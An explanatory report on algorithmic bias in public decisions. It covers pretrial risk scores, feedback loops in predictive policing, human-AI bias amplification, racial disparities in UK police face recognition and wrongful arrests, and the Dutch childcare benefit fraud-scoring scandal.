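| Others wrongly flagged | 45 of 444 (10%) | 12 of 444 (3%) |
| Black people missed | 62 of 262 (24%) | 133 of 262 (51%) |
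| Others missed | 89 of 179 (50%) | 128 of 179 (72%) |
| Total errors | 292 | 300 |

The gap in false positive rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 5, with only eight more errors overall. But the new model achieved this largely by flagging fewer people, which led to 102 fewer false positives and 110 more misses. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each error is. Chouldechova cites estimates that a miss is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false positive. Even at 2.6, the total harm from errors would rise by about a third. But someone who thinks a needless stay in jail is worse than a missed rearrest would consider the change an improvement.

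Developers may be able to make scores fairer without giving up accuracy. Emily Black and others, whom Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite, point out that many different models usually predict an outcome about equally well, so a developer can look for one with a smaller racial gap. The impossibility theorem still applies, but few tools are likely to be so accurate that no fairer model could match them.

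### How judges use the scores

Courts continue to use risk scores despite the dispute. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) was in use across Kentucky, Utah and New Jersey in early 2024, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024). *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, June 2026) reports that dozens of American jurisdictions provide it to judges. Unlike COMPAS, the PSA has a published list of inputs: the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. Each jurisdiction adds its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation.

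Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. Judges who saw the PSA released 23.6% of defendants without cash bail, compared with 18.3% for judges who did not see it. Seeing the PSA therefore made judges somewhat more lenient, but they still required cash bail in 72% of the cases where the tool recommended release without bail.

The researchers also question whether risk is the right thing to predict. A high score means a defendant is likely to get into trouble if released without bail, but not that bail would prevent it. Some people would be arrested again either way, and bail could make a new arrest more likely for others, so the judge needs to know what difference bail would make.

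*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that found less effect. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges followed the PSA's recommendation 70% of the time, but seeing it did not significantly change their false positive or miss rates, a result that held across race and sex. The reviewers conclude that such tools have had modest effects at most, and report no sign that judges rely on them too heavily.

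Some judges have good reasons to depart from a score. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and others, a minority did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, partly because they jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

Judges' departures from risk scores can also introduce bias. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia, which introduced risk scores for sentencing. Black defendants received sentences 12% to 24% longer than white defendants with the same score, even after the researchers allowed for the sentence that state guidelines recommended. Making the score fairer would not remove that difference, because it arose from how judges treated people with equal scores.

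## Predictive policing and feedback loops

Place-based predictive policing uses software to forecast from crime records which streets will have the most crime, so that officers can patrol there first. Officers record the crimes they find, and those records go into the next forecast. A neighbourhood that police already watch closely could therefore attract more and more of their attention, even if it has no more crime than others. This is the standard example of a feedback loop in AI, although much of the evidence for it comes from simulations.

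One of the first such products was PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, which almost sixty US cities used by 2015, as Jabri reports in *Algorithmic Policing* (2023). It divides a city into boxes 500 feet square and predicts a crime rate for each. Officers get a map of the boxes with the highest predictions and patrol them when they are not answering calls. The model comes from research on earthquakes, which tend to set off aftershocks nearby. Each recorded crime raises the prediction for its box, and the effect then fades:

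$$\lambda_n(t)=\mu_n+\sum_{t_i<t}\theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

Here $\lambda_n(t)$ is the predicted rate for box $n$ at time $t$, $\mu_n$ is the box's baseline rate, and the $t_i$ are the times of earlier recorded crimes in that box. The parameter $\theta$ sets how much each crime adds, and $\omega$ sets how quickly the effect fades.

The formula does not use race, and the company presented this omission as a safeguard for civil rights. But the model learns only from crimes that police know about, and police do not watch every neighbourhood equally. *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the phones of nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large US cities. Officers spent 0.36% more time in a neighbourhood for each extra percentage point of Black residents, and a disparity remained after the researchers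 controlled for crime, population density and socioeconomic status.

### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug crime without police data, they combined a national health survey that asks about drug use with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests clustered in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as other areas.

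Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each area. If police had followed its predictions, they would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate. So far, the algorithm had only reproduced a bias in the records. To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The predictions for the targeted areas then rose further above those for other areas.

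Civil rights organisations took up the concern, but the study has limits. The Markup noted in *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) and its accompanying analysis that the study did not use predictions that a police force had actually received. Critics also questioned whether a survey of where drug users live can show where drug crime happens. Lum's organisation, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near home. It added, correctly, that the loop would appear even if the drug-use estimates were wrong. However, the loop does depend on the assumption that extra patrols lead to extra records.

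### The arithmetic of a loop

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, and the urn holds a ball for each past crime record, red for district A and black for district B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, he or she adds another ball of that colour.

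Suppose that A and B have equal amounts of crime, but the police start with 60 records from A and 40 from B. They send out 100 patrols a month, and half of all patrols find a crime wherever they go. This table shows the average number of records from A and B, with A's share in brackets, under three policies:

| | Patrols in proportion to records | All patrols to the district with more records | Patrols in proportion, with a correction |
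|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 and 40 (60%) | 60 and 40 (60%) | 60 and 40 (60%) |
| Month 1 | 90 and 60 (60%) | 110 and 40 (73%) | 72 and 52 (58%) |
| Month 2 | 120 and 80 (60%) | 160 and 40 (80%) | 84 and 64 (57%) |
| Month 3 | 150 and 100 (60%) | 210 and 40 (84%) | 96 and 76 (56%) |
| Month 12 | 420 and 280 (60%) | 660 and 40 (94%) | 208 and 188 (53%) |

With proportional patrols, A gets 60 patrols in the first month, which find 30 crimes, and B gets 40, which find 20. The new records split 60 to 40, like the old ones. On average, the gap neither widens nor closes, however much data the police collect. In the urn model, where chance plays a part, A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution with parameters 60 and 40, and will probably fall between 55% and 65%. If the police had started with six records for A and four for B, it could easily be anywhere from 45% to 75%.

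Sending every patrol to the district with more recorded crime creates a runaway feedback loop, because the patrols then add to that district's records. PredPol's maps work somewhat like this, since they show officers only the boxes with the highest predicted crime.

Allocating patrols in proportion to recorded crime can also concentrate them in one district if the districts have different crime rates. Suppose a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. B should then get about 52% of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues proved that it eventually gets all of them. This would take a very long time with such a small difference. Starting from an even split, B's records would have to grow about 30-billion-fold before B got nine patrols in ten. Patrols concentrate much faster when the difference is larger and the system stops using old records, as PredPol does. Ensign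 and colleagues simulated 1,000 days in the two parts of Oakland with the most drug records. One should have received 57% of the patrols but ended up with practically all of them.

Their correction discards some records to make up for uneven patrols. If A gets 60% of the patrols, the police ignore 60% of the crimes that patrols find in A and 40% of those they find in B. In the first month that leaves 12 new records from each district, so the original imbalance matters less as records accumulate. More generally, if $p$ is the share of patrols that go to A, and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the chances that a visit finds a crime, then

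$$\frac{\text{new records kept from A}}{\text{new records kept from B}}=\frac{p\,\lambda_A(1-p)}{(1-p)\,\lambda_B\,p}=\frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_B}$$

The patrol shares cancel out, so the new records reflect the true crime rates. This works only if both districts get some patrols. If police never patrol B, adjusting A's records can't show what they would have found in B.

Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm in 300 year-long simulations. With the correction, each area's share of patrols fluctuated around the right value instead of varying wildly from run to run, although the forecasts were still noisy.

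Residents' reports weaken the loop, because people can report crimes in places that no patrol visits. But in the urn model, reports did not remove the loop even when they counted as much as the crimes police found. Reports can also be skewed. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and others, in which districts where victims reported fewer crimes got fewer predicted hotspots, regardless of how much crime they had. Ensign and colleagues' correction might not fix this, because it assumes that reports follow the true crime rate.

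### Evidence from real patrols

The main counter-evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes to patrol. Either the algorithm behind PredPol or a human analyst had chosen the boxes, and the officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared the arrests on the two kinds of day. Their counts, adjusted for an unequal number of days in one division, add up as follows:

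| | Analysts' maps | Algorithm's maps |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the three divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black share of these arrests | 41% | 41% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black share of arrests inside the boxes | 49% | 56% |
| Arrests per recorded crime inside the boxes | 9.9% | 8.9% |

Brantingham and colleagues found no significant racial difference across the divisions or inside the boxes, though the numbers inside the boxes are too small to rule out a moderate one. The algorithm's boxes had nearly twice as many arrests but also more than twice as many recorded crimes, which the researchers attribute to better forecasts.

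The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts to this algorithm did not greatly change who got arrested, but it is much weaker evidence about feedback loops. The analysts' maps may have been biased too, and because the two kinds of map alternated daily, any distortion that built up in the crime records could have affected both. The forecasts also relied on crimes that victims usually report, and Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that "pessimism may be warranted" about systems that use arrests or crimes over which police have discretion. There is also a conflict of interest, as Jabri describes the team that wrote the original report on the trial, including Brantingham and Mohler, as affiliated with PredPol.

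Jabri's working paper studies an unnamed US jurisdiction of over a million people that added two types of burglary to its PredPol forecasts in November 2019. This changed the boxes that officers saw, but the software kept calculating the old ones in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers received with similar boxes that they did not. Serious crime was about 30% lower in the boxes officers received. Traffic incidents, which police mostly discover themselves, appeared to rise by nearly half, but this result was only marginally significant. In and around the boxes, arrests for serious violent crime fell for white people without a proportional fall for Black people.

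These results suggest that the direction of the loop depends on the type of crime. If patrols prevent burglaries, fewer burglaries are recorded and the next forecast for that box falls, but if patrols mainly uncover offences that would otherwise go unrecorded, the forecast rises. The jurisdiction did not use traffic incidents in its forecasts, so recording more of them could not raise later forecasts. It did use calls about gunfire, which became more frequent in the boxes officers were given.

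In Haverhill, Massachusetts, according to The Markup, PredPol recommended patrols in neighbourhoods with three times the city's average Latino population and twice its average low-income population. This does not show that the forecasts were wrong, since actual crime may also have differed between neighbourhoods. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a British study, notes that there is little research on how accurate such forecasts are.

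Researchers have observed forecasts sending police disproportionately to some minority neighbourhoods, and patrols changing what gets recorded there. The evidence that the new records then skew later forecasts more and more still comes from simulations.

Replacing the software with older methods might not help. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared PredPol's algorithm with conventional hot-spot maps, which show where recorded crimes are densest. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five of eight scenarios and the highest average accuracy in seven. But its bias grew faster, so it might have done worse over a longer period. In some scenarios the extra police went to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

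### Loops through people's judgement

A feedback loop can also work through people's judgments. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers chose "sad" 65% of the time.

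The model amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. They were right only 63% of the time, and a model trained on such noisy answers can predict more of them correctly by guessing the more common one, as with the photographs of cooks. To check this, Glickman and Sharot put the same three-point bias into two new sets of labels. A model trained on otherwise accurate labels had a three-point bias, while one trained on otherwise random labels chose "sad" every time.

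Another 50 people then did the task with the model's advice. They gave their own answer, saw the model's and could change theirs. When the model disagreed, they switched 33% of the time. Their initial answers also changed, from "sad" 49.9% of the time before they encountered the model to 56.3% while working with it. That is an effect size of 0.84 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider large.

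Glickman and Sharot repeated this stage with human advice, and also with false labels, using 50 new participants each time:

| Source of the advice | What the researchers called it | "Sad" answers before seeing each piece of advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | Rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last |
| AI | Human | Rose from 50.5% to 55.3% |
| Humans | AI | Rose from 49.0% to 54.6% |
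| Humans | Human | No significant change (51.5% on average, compared with 50.6% beforehand) |

People therefore learned more bias from AI partly because they believed it was AI, and partly because its advice was more biased. The human advisers, who had studied the first group's answers, chose "sad" only 55% of the time.

AI advice can also improve people's judgement. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that overestimated by 25 points, their average bias rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points, an effect size of 0.28. An accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two algorithms had about the same influence.

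### Generated images and later models

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, an image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, 44.3% of financial managers are men of any race.

Participants saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose who was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time. They then viewed the generated images, three at a time for a second and a half, and repeated the task, choosing the white man 38.2% of the time. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The experiment had 100 participants across both groups, and the difference between the groups had an effect size of 0.46. A follow-up with a slightly different task gave similar results.

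The images clearly moved people's choices towards the generator's stereotype. It is less clear whether they made those choices less accurate, because white men could plausibly make up either 32% or 38% of American financial managers. Glickman and Sharot also did not establish how long the effect lasts.

Generated images and text can become training data for later models, which would create a loop with no human judgement in between. In the experiment with faces, the model copied a bias in consistent labels without enlarging it, and AI output tends to be more consistent than human answers. A model trained on another model's output might therefore inherit its bias without adding much to it. But this is an extrapolation from a small model that sorted faces into two categories, and image generators and chatbots may behave differently.

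Experiments have also found that people pick up bias from AI. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, asked 782 people to choose character traits for strangers from their photographs. Advice that matched gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped than before. Advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the bias, although it was less persuasive. In two of the four experiments, the "AI" advice was a list of traits the researchers had prepared, and in the other two, GPT-3.5 wrote descriptions based on traits they had chosen.

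Warnings may help people avoid picking up an AI system's bias. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people diagnose a fictitious disease with advice from a biased system, then continue without it. Participants picked up less of the bias when told that the system was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about AI errors and bias also helped, but people who received it still made more mistakes than people who had no AI advice.

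## Face recognition in police work

Police use face recognition to decide whom to investigate. In a retrospective search, software compares a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, with photographs of known people. In live face recognition, cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. Officers can also photograph someone with a phone and run a search on the spot. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, forces across the UK use retrospective searches, and 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live face recognition in March 2026.

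### How a search works

The software finds the face in the picture and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. Developers train it on large collections of photographs so that two pictures of the same person produce similar templates. The software then compares the new template with the template of every photograph in the database. Many systems compute the similarity score of two templates $x$ and $y$ as

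$$s(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

which is 1 when the templates match perfectly and falls as they diverge. Each product has its own scale, so a score of 0.8 from one product means nothing in another.

The police choose a threshold, and the software returns a candidate list of the photographs that score above it, highest score first. Without a threshold, the software returns the most similar faces it has, however poor the resemblance. A trained operator then compares the candidates with the original picture and passes any apparent match to an investigator, who is supposed to look for other evidence.

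A miss occurs when the unknown person is in the database but the software does not return their photograph. If the person is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, and the false positive rate is the share of these searches that return at least one candidate. The person harmed by a false positive is usually a stranger whose photograph is on file, not the person in the CCTV picture.

A single threshold can produce very different false positive rates for different groups. Suppose the software searches for people who are not in the database and, for each search, records the highest score that anyone in the database gets. These top scores average 0.60 in group A and 0.68 in group B, and in both groups they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08.

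| Threshold | False positive rate, group A | False positive rate, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10.6% | 40.1% | 4 |
| 0.80 | 0.6% | 6.7% | 11 |
| 0.90 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 34 |

A higher threshold reduces false matches for both groups and narrows the gap between their false match rates in percentage points, but it increases the ratio between those rates. A huge ratio can therefore occur even when both rates are tiny. A higher threshold also makes the system miss more true matches.

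Strangers in group B may score higher because the developers had fewer photographs of people like them, so the software learned less about what distinguishes their faces.

### From Gender Shades to the current tests

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru made the problem famous in *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested three commercial products that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The products were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and for at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. But guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, so the study provides little evidence about police searches.

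In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms on identifying people by their faces. Some of the tests checked whether two photographs showed the same person, as companies do when they verify drivers and couriers. False positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no gap between Asian and white faces, which supports the explanation that the gap comes from training data.

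NIST still tests new algorithms, and the gaps remain. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites an analysis from the Federation of American Scientists. The top system in March 2025 produced false positives 358 times as often for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The ratio compares two extreme groups and doesn't show how common the errors were.

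### The tests of the UK police database

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs, which they share through the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 face searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software comes from the company Cognitec. The government commissioned an independent test of the software and published the results in December 2025 as the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

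The laboratory recruited 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and mixed their photographs with about 180,000 custody photographs. These included equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The testers ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photographs they had left out.

With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The differences between groups appeared in the searches for absent people:

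| | Threshold 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person found, all groups | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| False positive rate, all groups | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
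| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black women was about a hundred times the rate for white women. Black men had a much lower rate than Asian men, which a comparison of only Black and white people would have missed. Rates were 2% to 5% for people under 42 and 0.1% for older people. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so their true rate at this threshold could plausibly be from 5% to 15%, but chance cannot explain the large gap between them and white women.

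At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives, but it missed 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men. A miss does not harm the person in the picture, but it may leave a victim's case unsolved.

The Home Office has not disclosed the threshold police use, but it stated that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at that setting. In the laboratory's tests, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. The Home Office also said the bias arose "in a limited set of circumstances", but if police were using one of those lower thresholds, the circumstances included ordinary searches for anyone who was not in the database.

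The laboratory also estimated who would wrongly top the list if police searches had the same ethnic mix as arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black people would make up about 10% of the searches and 25% of the false top candidates. For Asian people, the figures would be 8% and 31%. The test database probably inflates these shares because, unlike the real one, it had as many Black and Asian people as white people. The laboratory noted that the choice of whom to search for can affect the list more than the algorithm's bias does.

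### The threshold decision

Police chiefs knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, which draws on internal documents, reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council learned of the findings in September 2024 and then raised the threshold for a match to a level that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

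Whether the reversal was defensible depends on how many of the lost leads were correct, which the police have not published. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would have lost only about 7% of correct matches, but the forces lost three-quarters of their possible matches. Most of those may have been wrong. Alternatively, pictures from real crimes may score much lower than the laboratory's clear photographs, in which case the higher threshold made the police miss many correct identifications.

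Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, learned of it only in late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Two police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, wrote in a statement for their association, the APCC, that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards".

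The Home Office replied that trained staff check every possible match, so no decision rests on the algorithm alone. The department bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the old one. The police reissued their guidance and updated the assessments that their equality duty requires.

The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that the checks were less dependable than the Home Office had suggested. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage. Others made too few further enquiries, which led to inappropriate action in a few cases. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. According to CaraComp, the inspectorate's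 figures show 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned a possible match. That is far above the 14% under the stricter threshold.

Wilding and Boffey write that, as of November 2025, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But nobody knows how many people the police questioned because of a false match, and CaraComp reports that the inspectors found gaps in the search records.

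The government now plans to introduce a law on police use of face recognition and create an independent body with powers to enforce standards (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2026).

### A wrongful arrest in Kentucky

In the United States, several people have gone to jail after a false match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case of one of them, Alain Vizcay Osorio. A detective in Florence, Kentucky, used face recognition to look for a person who had presented an allegedly fraudulent cheque at a bank, and the software wrongly matched that person's picture to Osorio.

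That was the software's error, and police should expect such errors from any large search. According to Osorio's complaint, department policy treated a match only as a lead, which could not establish identity on its own. The complaint alleges that the detective relied on the match anyway and failed to investigate properly. Police arrested Osorio in 2024 and jailed him. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when the cheque was presented. Police might not have arrested him if they had checked his whereabouts first.

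Osorio sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that the detective was not immune from the claim at this stage. No court has yet decided whether the detective did what the complaint alleges. There is also no public evidence that bias in the algorithm contributed to the match.

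Other cases follow the same pattern. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that a woman spent six months in jail after a false match. Her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota had no evidence to corroborate the match. In Jacksonville, Florida, police treated candidate matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, according to *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026).

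In June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number of known wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States at "over a dozen in recent years". The true number is probably higher, because people can count a case only if they learn that police used the software. There is also no national record of searches, so nobody can calculate an error rate or compare rates between races.

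Police have to corroborate a face recognition match with evidence that does not depend on appearance, such as phone records or proof of where the person was. The software picks candidates because they look like the culprit, so if it picks the wrong person, a witness who is shown that person's photograph may well make the same mistake.

### Have the best algorithms closed the gap?

The police have a serious case for using face recognition. It helps them catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). It can also identify missing or dead people when other methods fail. Wilding and Boffey report that when the Home Office upgraded the national database's software in 2021, tests showed a sevenfold increase in correct matches.

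The figures for live use are better still. POST reports that London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25, ten of them false, and made 962 arrests. In a later pilot in Croydon, south London, the force claimed one false alert from almost half a million faces. It had not released the full evaluation when Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* appeared. A false alert can still be unpleasant. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says officers detained him for 30 minutes after London's cameras misidentified him.

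Supporters also argue that the best algorithms no longer have a meaningful racial gap. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites six suppliers for which NIST could detect no difference in false positives between demographic groups in database searches. Some of them supplied the FBI and US border officials. Most of the algorithms NIST tested, however, had higher false positive rates for some groups.

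The new British algorithm, from Idemia, provides even stronger support. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and kinds of search as the test of Cognitec's software. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong one was 3,051, so any threshold between them gave perfect results for every group. At a threshold low enough to produce false positives in 5% of searches, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, but even then the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant.

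These results show that a racial gap is not inevitable, but they are weaker evidence about police work, where the pictures are worse. The volunteers' faces were in focus and fully visible, and the testers retook many of the blurred photographs. The British inspectors found police searching with blurred pictures and with pictures that contained several faces. Photographs in the database can be poor too. A Scottish review found that a "sizeable portion" of custody images from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. The laboratory warns that scores change with image quality, so the thresholds that were safe in its test may not be safe for CCTV.

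The real database is also about 106 times the size of the one in the test, and every extra photograph is another chance of a false match. If each photograph had the same independent chance, a false positive rate of $p$ in the test would become

$$1-(1-p)^{106}$$

in a real search. A rate of 0.2%, which Cognitec's software had at a threshold of 0.85, would become 19%. The real increase is probably smaller, because errors cluster on certain faces. But even a perfect score over 3,914 searches doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will make no mistakes among 19 million photographs.

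Police also have to choose a suitable threshold and keep to it. The Metropolitan Police use 0.6 for live searches, where an earlier National Physical Laboratory test found no significant difference between groups. At 0.58 or below, there was a significant imbalance against Black people, according to ID Tech. The ICO noted in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that Essex Police paused their live searches after they themselves found possible accuracy and bias risks.

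Police forces may not have the best available algorithm. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec had newer versions than the one in the national database, and the company's results for the worst-affected group in NIST's tests had improved since 2018.

Officers would still choose whose face to scan even if the algorithm made no errors. South Wales Police officers used their phones to scan 271 people in 2025, and 24% of them were from ethnic minorities (Bot Mutiny, *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%*, 2026, citing the Guardian). Ethnic minorities make up about 7% of the area's population and 11% of the people arrested there. The force acknowledged "concerns about disproportionality" and is reviewing its approach.

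## Fraud scoring in Dutch childcare benefits

Welfare offices, like police forces, use software to choose whom to investigate. The Dutch tax authority used it to check claims for childcare benefit, which covers part of the cost of formal childcare for about 583,000 households. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal, which became a standard example of algorithmic discrimination, although software caused only part of the harm.

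### How the tax authority chose claims

The most detailed account is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which inspected the tax authority's offices and systems. From 2013 the tax authority used a model trained on examples of correct and incorrect claims. The more a new claim resembled the incorrect ones, the closer its risk score came to the maximum of 1. The model used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider.

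Each month the model scored all new and amended claims. One employee told the regulator that officials then checked the 100 claims with the highest scores. The authority said that officials checked, in principle, every claim that scored above 0.8 and the highest-scoring ones below that. Officials could not see why a claim had scored highly.

One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Being non-Dutch raised the score, though never enough on its own to make it high. In a hypothetical case, two parents submit identical claims that score 0.78 before the model considers nationality. If being non-Dutch adds 0.04 and this takes the score over the threshold for review, an official will check the non-Dutch parent's claim and may never look at the Dutch parent's.

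Nationality is somewhat relevant to childcare benefit, because foreigners qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it raised the scores of foreigners who were entitled to the benefit. The regulator ruled that using nationality this way was unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory. It based this on the lack of an objective justification, not on a comparison of false positive rates. The tax authority dropped the nationality indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict incorrect claims.

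The model counted anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, so it did not treat dual nationality as a risk, although news reports often say that the authority did. The authority did unlawfully keep records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities, and officials looked these up when they investigated organised fraud.

According to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Dutch citizens could also get a higher risk score for childcare benefit if they were on a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The article also reports that an audit found tax officials had focused on people with "a non-Western appearance". Officials' prejudices could therefore influence the scores even of people whom the nationality indicator did not affect.

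Officials also searched for suspects by nationality without using the model. In January 2014, they retrieved the records of every benefit applicant with Ghanaian nationality after a tip about false tax deductions by 120 to 150 people linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. Of these applicants, 6,047 had claimed childcare benefit. The officials' own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse. A month later, after a report about two suspicious identity numbers, they retrieved the records of all 363 Bulgarians who had recently claimed childcare benefit. The officials classified 246 of them as risky.

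### What happened to a family after a flag

A high score could delay a family's payments and lead officials to ask for more documents. Amnesty found that the authority often did not answer when parents asked what was wrong or missing. Some officials then stopped the benefit altogether. The authority paid the benefit in advance and checked claims later, so these parents owed money they had already spent on childcare.

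Suppose a family received €12,000 and could not prove that it had spent €300 of this on childcare. A proportionate correction would reclaim about €300, but an official who cancelled the whole claim would demand €12,000. Chermaine Leysner, a student with three children under six, received a bill for over €100,000, according to *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe*, an article reposted by Against Child Trafficking. Her ordeal lasted nine years, and she suffered from depression and burnout.

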